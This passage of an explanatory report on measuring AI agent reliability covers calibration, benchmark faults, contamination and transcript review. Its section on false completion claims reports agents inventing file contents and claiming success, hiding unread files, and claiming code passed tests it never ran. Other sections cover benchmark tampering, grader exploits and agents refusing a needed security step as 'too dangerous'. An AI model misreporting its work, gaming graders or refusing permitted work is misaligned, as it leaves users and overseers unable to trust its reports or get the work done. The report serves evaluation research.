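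Faults in a harness can distort the results in the same way. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that a missing software import in their GAIA harness made agents fail every task with an Excel file. An agent that fails these tasks every time gets a perfect outcome consistency score on them. According to Princeton University, the researchers fixed this problem and blocked three ways agents could reach the answers, including through copies of GAIA online, so figures from before and after these changes are not strictly comparable.

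### How far the results generalise

The study's two benchmarks don't cover everything agents do, and neither includes substantial programming work or tasks that take hours. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, so adding a third benchmark could change the overall findings.

Another limitation is that each benchmark was run with only one harness, and the choice of harness can substantially change a model's results. The researchers plan to test Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI. They connected to OpenAI's models through the company's older Chat Completions interface, which may have put those models at a disadvantage if it preserved less of their earlier reasoning between steps.

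Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness, and they warn that agents may be less reliable at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy. This is probably a smaller problem than it seems, because Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature zero as at higher temperatures in their programming tests, and Rabanser's team had to keep the providers' default settings for reasoning models.

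The combined reliability score is harder to defend. Consistency, predictability and robustness each count for a third. Outcome consistency is a third of the consistency score, so it makes up only a ninth of the total, the same as the consistency of costs. The Brier score alone determines the predictability third, and calibration and discrimination count only through it. These weights greatly affect the ranking. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, is last of the 15 agents in overall reliability but fifth in outcome consistency.

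Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice and advise users to look at the measures that matter for their own application. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a high score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the same measures but doesn't combine them into one score. It requires testers to set a minimum acceptable result for each measure before the runs begin. For a company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds, separate minimums are more useful than an average, because good robustness can't compensate for frequent wrong payments.

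### Does reliability follow from capability?

One objection to this approach is that it will become unnecessary as models improve, since an agent that never fails has no unreliability to measure.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent. They compare it to a perfectly accurate classifier, which is also perfectly fair because no group can have a higher error rate than another. But they argue that the point has little practical value, because researchers keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve, so there will always be realistic tasks on which agents fail. On those tasks, two equally accurate agents can still differ in how well they handle new wording and how consistently they fail, and developers can diagnose consistent failures more easily.

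The objection is partly right, because the formulas tie some of the measures to accuracy. If average accuracy is $a$, outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$, which is the score when every task has the same chance of success. An agent that always claims complete certainty gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Brier score when always certain |
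|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

An agent with 99% accuracy is almost automatically consistent and has a high Brier score. It is not necessarily robust, because accuracy on the original tasks doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy after a change. High accuracy also doesn't limit how severe the remaining failures are.

Accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92 across the tracker's 15 agents. Most of that comes from the Brier score, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the consistency score. The Brier score rises with accuracy even when an agent's confidence is uninformative, so the strong overall correlation doesn't show that more capable agents have become much more consistent.

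The claim that reliability has improved only slightly also depends on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku fails about five tasks in six but still has an overall reliability of 0.69, and the best agent has 0.87, so accuracy had far more room to rise. In their essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues note that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

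Princeton University reports that the newest models tested are clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but that their reliability improved less. It considers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, the predecessor is presumably the version of GPT-5.2 that used more reasoning, because GPT-5.5's overall reliability on GAIA is 0.79, up from 0.72 for the standard GPT-5.2. Almost none of that gain over the standard version comes from more consistent outcomes.

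As of late November 2026, the tracker had no model released after May, so it can't be used to settle the question for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Microsoft's ThinkingBox results include some later models and support the Princeton researchers' view on difficult tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had nearly the same average success on ThinkingBox, but Astra was far more consistent. The best agents on SWE-bench Pro V2 almost never fail, so they can no longer differ that much in consistency.

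## Whether agents know when they have failed

Someone who gives an agent dozens of jobs a day can't check every result, so they have to decide which ones to trust. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often see only the final report, not the record of the run.

An agent can report on its work by giving a probability, such as an 80% chance that its code works, by saying that the job is done, or by stopping to ask a person for help. An agent that does one of these well may do the others badly. The agent that exchanged Yusuf Rossi's keyboard, for example, stopped and passed the case to staff, but it gave them the wrong order status. A probability is the most flexible signal because the user can choose how high it must be before accepting a result unchecked.

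### Asking for a chance of success

In the Princeton experiments, newer models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates but did not consistently separate successes from failures. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of agents' confidence estimates in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They used 100 tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro and three models from late 2025. For each task, one agent wrote a fix and another running on the same model estimated the chance that the fix would succeed.

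Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the issue and the project's code but could not run or change anything. During the work, it read the transcript so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished fix. In a second version of this review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate at 75% of the run | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
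|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Almost all of the averages are far too high, and the estimates were poor at separating good fixes from bad ones. Discrimination scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, were between 0.53 and 0.64 before the models attempted the tasks and between 0.51 and 0.58 afterward. All three models did slightly better beforehand, when they had less information, though with 100 tasks these differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking fix raises the models' confidence. On one task for the web browser qutebrowser, the first estimate was 45%, because the agent might not find the exact name of a setting. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy fix that turned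 out to be wrong.

Agents' estimates of their chance of success usually fell during a run, mostly for reasons other than growing awareness of trouble. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 37% to 17%, starting above the true success rate of 27% and ending below it. It fell at least as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and discrimination at the last two checkpoints was only 0.52.

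*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reports more favourable results for newer models on tasks in physical or simulated environments. The models at first predicted near-complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the actual result, and their assessments after the task were more accurate. These agents may judge their own success better because they can observe much of what their actions achieved, while a coding agent can't see the hidden tests. Claude's falling estimates are still a reason for caution, because an average estimate can approach the true success rate without helping anyone distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

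Training an agent to predict failure may work better than asking it how confident it is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to state at each step how confident it is that the task will succeed. The training method already has the agent attempt each task several times, so every run is labeled a success or failure without extra work. After training, a weak agent's confidence reliably predicted the outcome early in the task across several environments. An operator could use these predictions to decide whether to let the agent continue, have it check its work, or call in a person.

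### Looking for bugs and asking another model

The instruction to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates of any method that Kaddour and colleagues tried on finished work. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The instruction also raised the cost of reviewing each task from $0.23 to $0.52.

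If most of an agent's estimates are too high, lowering them all by the same amount will make it look better calibrated, even if it has found no problems. This happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on good fixes and 12 on bad ones. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real problems. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on good fixes and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, though neither difference was statistically significant. One fix that failed had added a missing field to a book search. In an ordinary review, its estimated chance of being correct was 85%. In the search for bugs, the estimate was 25%, because another function would still leave the field out of the results.

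Having a different model review the work didn't help in a small test with 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own fixes a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. All of these estimates were too high, and neither model was better at telling good fixes from bad when it reviewed the other's work than when it reviewed its own. Agreement between models didn't mean they were right either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same result on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

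### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and gets 700 right. For each task it states one of four confidence levels, and its success rate at each level matches the stated confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. The user accepts every result with confidence at or above some threshold and has a person check the rest.

| Stated confidence | Tasks at this level | Wrong at this level | Accepted with the threshold here | Errors let through |
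|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 600 | 60 |
| 50% | 240 | 120 | 840 | 180 |
| 25% | 160 | 120 | 1,000 | 300 |

With a threshold of 80%, the person checks 400 tasks and 60 errors get through. Raising it to 95% catches 40 of those errors but adds 200 checks, 160 of them on correct work.

The best threshold depends on costs. If a check costs $r$ and always finds the error, and an undetected error costs $e$, accepting a result with confidence $c$ is cheaper on average when $(1-c)e < r$. The threshold is therefore

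$$c^* = 1-\frac{r}{e}$$

If a check costs $5 and an error costs $50, the threshold is 90%. The user then pays $3,000 for 600 checks and $1,000 for 20 errors, or $4,000 in total. Checking everything would cost $5,000, and accepting everything would cost $15,000.

Suppose a second agent also gets 700 tasks right but, like agent B, reports the same confidence every time, here 70%. It is also perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 90% the user has to check every result. If the user instead accepts 600 results at random, about 180 will be wrong, three times as many as with the first agent. The second agent's discrimination is 0.5, compared with 0.84 for the first.

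GPT-5.2-Codex came close to this second case. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the confidence it stated after doing the work into a more realistic success rate, which cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But this rescaling kept the estimates in the same order, so discrimination stayed at 0.58.

### False claims of completion

Most users never ask the agent for a numerical confidence estimate and rely on its statement that the work is done. The agent's own transcript shows that some of these statements are false.

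Agents sometimes falsely claim that code works or has passed a test when it never ran. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents, found that six of the reports on newly created agents were unsupported. In four of the six, the final version of the code, or of the part the claim was about, had never run.

Agents also describe partial work as complete. In a real session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to check, item by item, that a feature was finished. The agent replied that all 10 tasks were in place, but the developer then hit an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

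Agents also sometimes report invented results. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* includes tests in which the download tool is unavailable. Instead of reporting the failure, some agents made up the file's contents, saved them and reported success.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured partial work on tasks that agents could have finished. They asked 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. One task was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fitted into each model's working memory. A file counted as read if the agent had received even one line that appeared in no other file.

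Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or didn't disclose the unread files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the 988 runs where the agent mentioned no unread files, a user who assumed a full review would have been right at most 37% of the time (366 runs).

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the agents usually hid this in the report. The tasks were designed to be long and tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates shouldn't be applied to everyday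 work.

Two studies examined everyday work using SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 agent reports against the transcripts and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling of success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The two figures are compatible because a report can overstate one detail without seriously misleading anyone.

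Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the share of training runs in which the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of environments, this share was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed completion less often than earlier models in simulated scenarios.

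| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, training runs of Mythos 5.1 | Clear contradictions only | 0.18% of runs |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim | 37% of reports |
| Smyth and colleagues | Unread files that the report hides | 55% of runs |

Differences in definitions and tasks explain much of this range, so a single rate of "false claims" means little unless the definition and task are given. The downward trend within Anthropic's measurements is more informative. In a June test, Anthropic gave models the transcript of a failed coding run and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models hid the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 hid them much less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. The transcripts were shorter than those of similar failures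 in real use.

Another weakness of simulated scenarios is that models may recognise them as tests. A review of Mythos 5.1's internal activity linked this recognition to a concrete choice in 35% of its audit transcripts, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The share rose to 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic hasn't shown how much this changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

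### Checking the report against the transcript

A second model is much more useful when it checks specific claims against the transcript than when it estimates the overall chance of success. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that looks for evidence for each claim in a report. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

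An agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success, even without a checker. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the transcripts contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

An agent can truthfully report that its work passed the available tests even if those tests missed a bug. *AgentSWE* therefore doesn't count a report as false just because the work later fails a hidden test.

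The opposite error affects the confidence experiments, because the tests for some of the original SWE-bench Pro tasks rejected correct work. A few of the "overconfident" estimates in Kaddour's experiment may have been right, but faulty tests are unlikely to explain a gap as large as Gemini's 55 points. Asking agents to look for bugs first also lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points on the same fixes, so a threshold chosen with one prompt may be wrong for another.

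Agents can also learn to make false claims from how their training is graded. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its 2025 model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. Those reviews were tedious but possible, and training models to admit failure on impossible tasks may not make them honest about work they could have finished.

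## Checking the benchmarks for errors, leaks and loopholes

A benchmark score can be misleading even when an agent gets the same result every time. A test may reject correct work or accept wrong work, the model may have seen the answers in training, or the agent may be able to interfere with the grader.

### How grading errors change a score

Suppose an agent really completes a share $p$ of its tasks. The grader rejects a share $\beta$ of correct work (false fails) and accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong work (false passes). The score that people see is then

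$$\text{observed score} = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

A benchmark of 1,000 tasks might have a grader that rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 5% of wrong work. If a strong agent gets 900 tasks right, the grader rejects 90 of those and accepts 5 of the 100 wrong results, so the agent scores 81.5% instead of 90%. If a weak agent gets 200 tasks right, it loses 20 of them but gains 40 from its 800 wrong results, so it scores 22% instead of 20%. The errors cancel out only when the agent's true success rate is $p = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of wrong work accepted and $\beta$ is the share of correct work rejected. In this example, that rate is one third.

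False fails therefore matter more as agents improve. With this grader, a perfect agent would score only 90%, and a true gap of 10 points between two agents would shrink to 8.5.

The formula assumes that each error rate is the same for every agent, which may not be true. If a test requires a detail that the instructions leave out, an agent that remembers the original solution will pass, while one that solves the problem in its own way may fail. The first agent then has a lower $\beta$, so the errors can change the agents' ranking as well as their scores.

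### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit that checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

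The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

- **Tests that were too strict (49 tasks).** One task concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name. An agent that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails.
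- **Tests that checked for extra features (26 tasks).** In the mathematics library SymPy, one description reports a single bug. The tests also cover two others that the original developers fixed at the same time.
- **Other faults (7 tasks).**

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 often failed them, rather than at random, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, but the 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

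This selection also made the audit poor at finding false passes. A task whose tests accept almost anything would be easy for o3, so it would probably not be among the 138. A study by Yu and colleagues (cited in Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*) looked for false passes and found that agents had passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect fixes. Weak tests had made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

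### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but later withdrew that recommendation. The success rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of those tasks.

An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them tell real gaps in the instructions from ones a competent programmer could fill by looking at nearby files. In the other review, five engineers judged each task, forming their own view before reading the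 filter's analysis.

The review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The two reviews differed most on tests that cover too little of the requested feature, which can let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The other main faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher.

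A model can pass a broken task. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In some cases the tests were probably too weak to catch an incomplete fix. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the tests required.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken and advises developers to examine its results carefully. It now wants experienced programmers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Both SWE-bench sets take their tasks from the history of real projects, where developers wrote the tests to check a specific change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees.

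### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

A grader that compares databases can fail correct work if its answer key is wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared τ-bench's answer keys with the policies its agents must follow, and corrected 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

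Other answer keys accepted only one of several valid results. One required a new booking to have no checked bags, although a booking with three free bags also met the customer's request. Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the airline requests and 53 of the 115 retail requests were too vague. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file.

They released a corrected version of the benchmark and ran three models on both versions. The scores are averages over three runs.

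| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. With only 50 tasks, the original six-point spread could easily be chance, but GPT-5's new 20-point lead over Qwen probably isn't, so the faulty answer keys had probably hidden a real difference between the models. Clearer requests may also explain part of the rise, because the corrected version adds missing details to the customers' instructions.

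Some of the 24 corrections are less convincing than others. One only removes unnecessary searches and arithmetic from the answer key, which can't affect a check of the final database. Another concerns a customer who claims that someone already approved a cancellation by phone. The corrected key has the agent cancel the booking, but many companies would prefer the original key, which had the agent look up the booking and leave it alone.

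In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the same 50 tasks before they knew of that audit. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that more capable agents failed more often, both possible signs of a faulty task. They found 25 faulty tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

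The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, including 20 marked as faulty in both. The rough size of the problem is therefore well established, but people can reasonably disagree about individual tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also used two language models to look for faults. Of the 25 tasks that people had marked as faulty, GPT-5 flagged 23 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24. GPT-5 also flagged 12 other tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 9. Models like these are useful for a first pass, as in OpenAI's second audit, but people still need to check what they flag.

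Removing the 25 faulty tasks, which made up half the benchmark, raised the average pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed) of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the faulty tasks alone therefore works out to about 1.6%. Because almost none of the agents could pass these tasks reliably, the tasks were of little use for identifying which agents were dependable.

Errors in other benchmarks have also made agents' scores too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of METR's tasks, that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16%. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the ranges of accepted numerical answers were too narrow, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

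### An agent that does nothing

The airline tasks also contain errors that let agents pass when they should fail. In 38% of the tasks, the customer asks for something the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that a program that returned only empty replies passed all of these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

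Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing still test whether it follows the policy under pressure, because it can fail them by giving in to the customer. But they can't distinguish an agent that understood the request and refused it from one that crashed. A score of 45% is seven points above the 38% an agent would get by doing nothing.

A later version, τ²-bench, has the same problem. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks where a run that does nothing gets the same grade as a correct one. In the same study, a program that does nothing failed all 72 tasks it was tested on from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science 0.1.

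### A checklist for benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to address problems like these, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has three parts.

Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Benchmark designers should specify tool versions, clear out files left over from earlier tasks, and keep the answers where the agent can't reach them. They should also write a program that solves each task, to prove it can be solved, and investigate odd patterns, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones.

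Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. The requirements depend on the type of grader. A text comparison should accept different ways of writing the same answer and reject a reply that lists every possible answer. Software tests need to cover unusual inputs. A database check should accept every correct final state and look for changes the agent shouldn't have made. Designers who use a language model as the judge need evidence that it agrees with people.

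The third part covers reporting. Benchmark developers should publish the tasks and the grading software, estimate how much known faults affect the scores, report statistical uncertainty, and include simple baselines. Including an agent that does nothing as a baseline would have exposed the problem in τ-bench immediately.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks in 2025. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The resulting errors varied widely in size. The table also includes CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used to show how the checklist can guide repairs.

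| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | An empty program scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Paid programming jobs | Agents can tamper with the tests | A score of 100% is possible without any work |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Test inputs are too similar | Scores about 31 points too high |
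| CVE-Bench | Attacks on websites | The grader accepts signs of an attack that may not have worked | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operating a computer | Websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The first two effects are scores that a program could get without doing the tasks, so they don't show how wrong the published scores of ordinary agents were. For the KernelBench figure, however, Zhu and colleagues re-examined code that an AI system had already produced. The OSWorld figure also comes from an actual agent. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, so the agent could fail them however well it worked.

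The checklist can't rank benchmarks by accuracy because each item counts equally, and a benchmark that meets almost every requirement can still have one fault that makes its scores meaningless.

### Testing for contamination

A sound task can still give a misleading score if the model saw the task or its answer in training. This is a particular risk for SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks, solutions and underlying projects are all public.

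OpenAI tested for contamination by trying to get models to recall the original fixes. It gave GPT-5 each task's details and fix, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task.

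In one example, from the web framework Django, the prompt hinted that the software shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition in the fix, which also checks for a missing password, although the hint mentioned only the username. This is strong evidence that the model had seen the fix. The example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker because the model quoted lines that the fix deleted. It may have remembered only the old code, which an agent receives with the task anyway.

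A test like this can prove that a model saw particular material, but not where. Later versions of Django contain the fix, so GPT-5.2 could have learned it from Django's own code instead of a copy of the benchmark. If a model doesn't recall the fix, it may still have seen it, since another prompt might have worked. Recall also doesn't show how much seeing the fix raised the model's score.

There is more direct evidence that memory helped on some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and correctly linked it to Django 4.1. The test was faulty, but the model passed because contamination had exposed it to what the original developers had done.

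Newer tasks can also help detect contamination, because a model can't have memorised a bug fix made after its training ended. A lower score on newer tasks suggests contamination, but those tasks may also be harder. Suppose a model scores 80% on tasks from 2023 and 65% on tasks from after its training. An older model whose training data included neither set can help explain the drop. If it scores 30% on both, the two sets are probably about equally hard, which makes contamination a more likely explanation. This comparison works only for a while, because the new tasks will probably end up in the training data of later models.

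Rewording a task tests only whether a model depends on recognising the original wording. Kim and colleagues' casual rewrites kept the original code and error messages, so a model could still have recognised the bug and remembered its fix.

Private tasks give better protection because a model can't find them on the public web. OpenAI points to GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. A good score on private tasks is evidence that the model didn't rely on published answers. But privacy makes errors harder to find. Outsiders discovered many of the faults in τ-bench and Terminal-Bench because they could read the tasks. Private tasks can also leak over time, since anyone who tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the developer the tasks.

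When OpenAI tested for recall, contamination was much rarer in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete SWE-bench Pro fix word for word. But a large share of SWE-bench Pro's tasks turned out to be broken, so low contamination doesn't guarantee that a benchmark's tests are sound.

### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight prominent agent benchmarks. The researchers wrote a program to exploit weaknesses in the testing software, rather than looking for mistakes in individual tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored 100% or almost 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without completing any tasks.

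The researchers blame poor isolation between the software that runs an agent and the software that grades it. The two should be separate, but in these benchmarks the program being tested could influence its own grade. Hao Wang, the doctoral student who led the work, told Buntz that benchmark builders often skip design stages that are standard in ordinary software development.

The audit shows that these benchmarks can be gamed, but not that any agent on their leaderboards gamed them. The Berkeley program was built to find loopholes, whereas an ordinary agent may never look for one. An agent that honestly completes 80% of its tasks and cheats successfully on one in ten of the rest would score 82%. So even a benchmark that can be gamed completely may give a nearly correct score to an agent that rarely cheats.

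Some agents have cheated, for example by copying answers from published datasets, and reading the transcripts is usually the way to find out. A high score on a benchmark that the Berkeley audit found vulnerable is weak evidence of ability unless someone has checked how the agent got it.

### Repairs since the audits

Several benchmarks now have corrected versions, including SWE-bench Pro V2. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of these corrections came from Amazon, where Cuadron and colleagues work, and several from Anthropic. On its *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, Princeton HAL warns readers about the 24 faulty tasks and directs them to the version that leaves those tasks out.

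Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May. One task's instructions specified one dialect of SQL, a database query language, but its tests required another. Eight tasks had allowed too little computing power or time for at least one valid approach. After the repairs, the largest score improvement was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, and every task can now be solved by at least one agent.

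These repairs raised Terminal-Bench scores without greatly changing the order of the agents, so the faults had mainly made agents look weaker than they were. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents before and after the repairs and found a correlation of 0.958 between the two rankings. Faults in other benchmarks can distort rankings more, as GPT-5's jump from last to first on τ-bench shows.

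Closing loopholes of the kind the Berkeley team exploited requires keeping the grader and the answers out of the agent's reach, which correcting tasks doesn't do. Zhu and colleagues made this kind of repair to CVE-Bench, blocking an unintended shortcut that let agents pass one type of task. The change lowered agents' success rates by 10 points.

A corrected benchmark can also develop new faults. Nine of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks broke because external dependencies changed after the benchmark's release. The Terminal-Bench team has therefore introduced continuous validation, which uses automatic checks and a language model to look for faults.

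## Reading the records of what agents did

A benchmark score gives only the result of each run. Someone has to examine the transcript to find out whether an agent solved a task, copied the answer or failed because of a broken tool. Few evaluators can read every transcript. The 21,730 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* involved about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or roughly 115,000 per run. A language model usually searches the transcripts, and people check what it finds.

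### From a question to a count

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains the process with an example from cybersecurity. Agents had to find hidden strings of text by breaking into simulated systems, and their scores were unexpectedly low. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the test. After removing incomplete runs, they had 1,247 transcripts from four models, and they read a small sample.

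A random sample shows what ordinary runs look like. Dubois and colleagues also recommend picking runs that are likely to reveal a problem, such as runs that hit a limit, runs from tasks with mixed results, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Runs picked this way help find problems, but they can't show how common those problems are.

In the example, some agents declined a necessary step because it was "too dangerous". The researchers searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed refusals that used other words. A language model can search by meaning instead, if it has a precise definition of what to look for.

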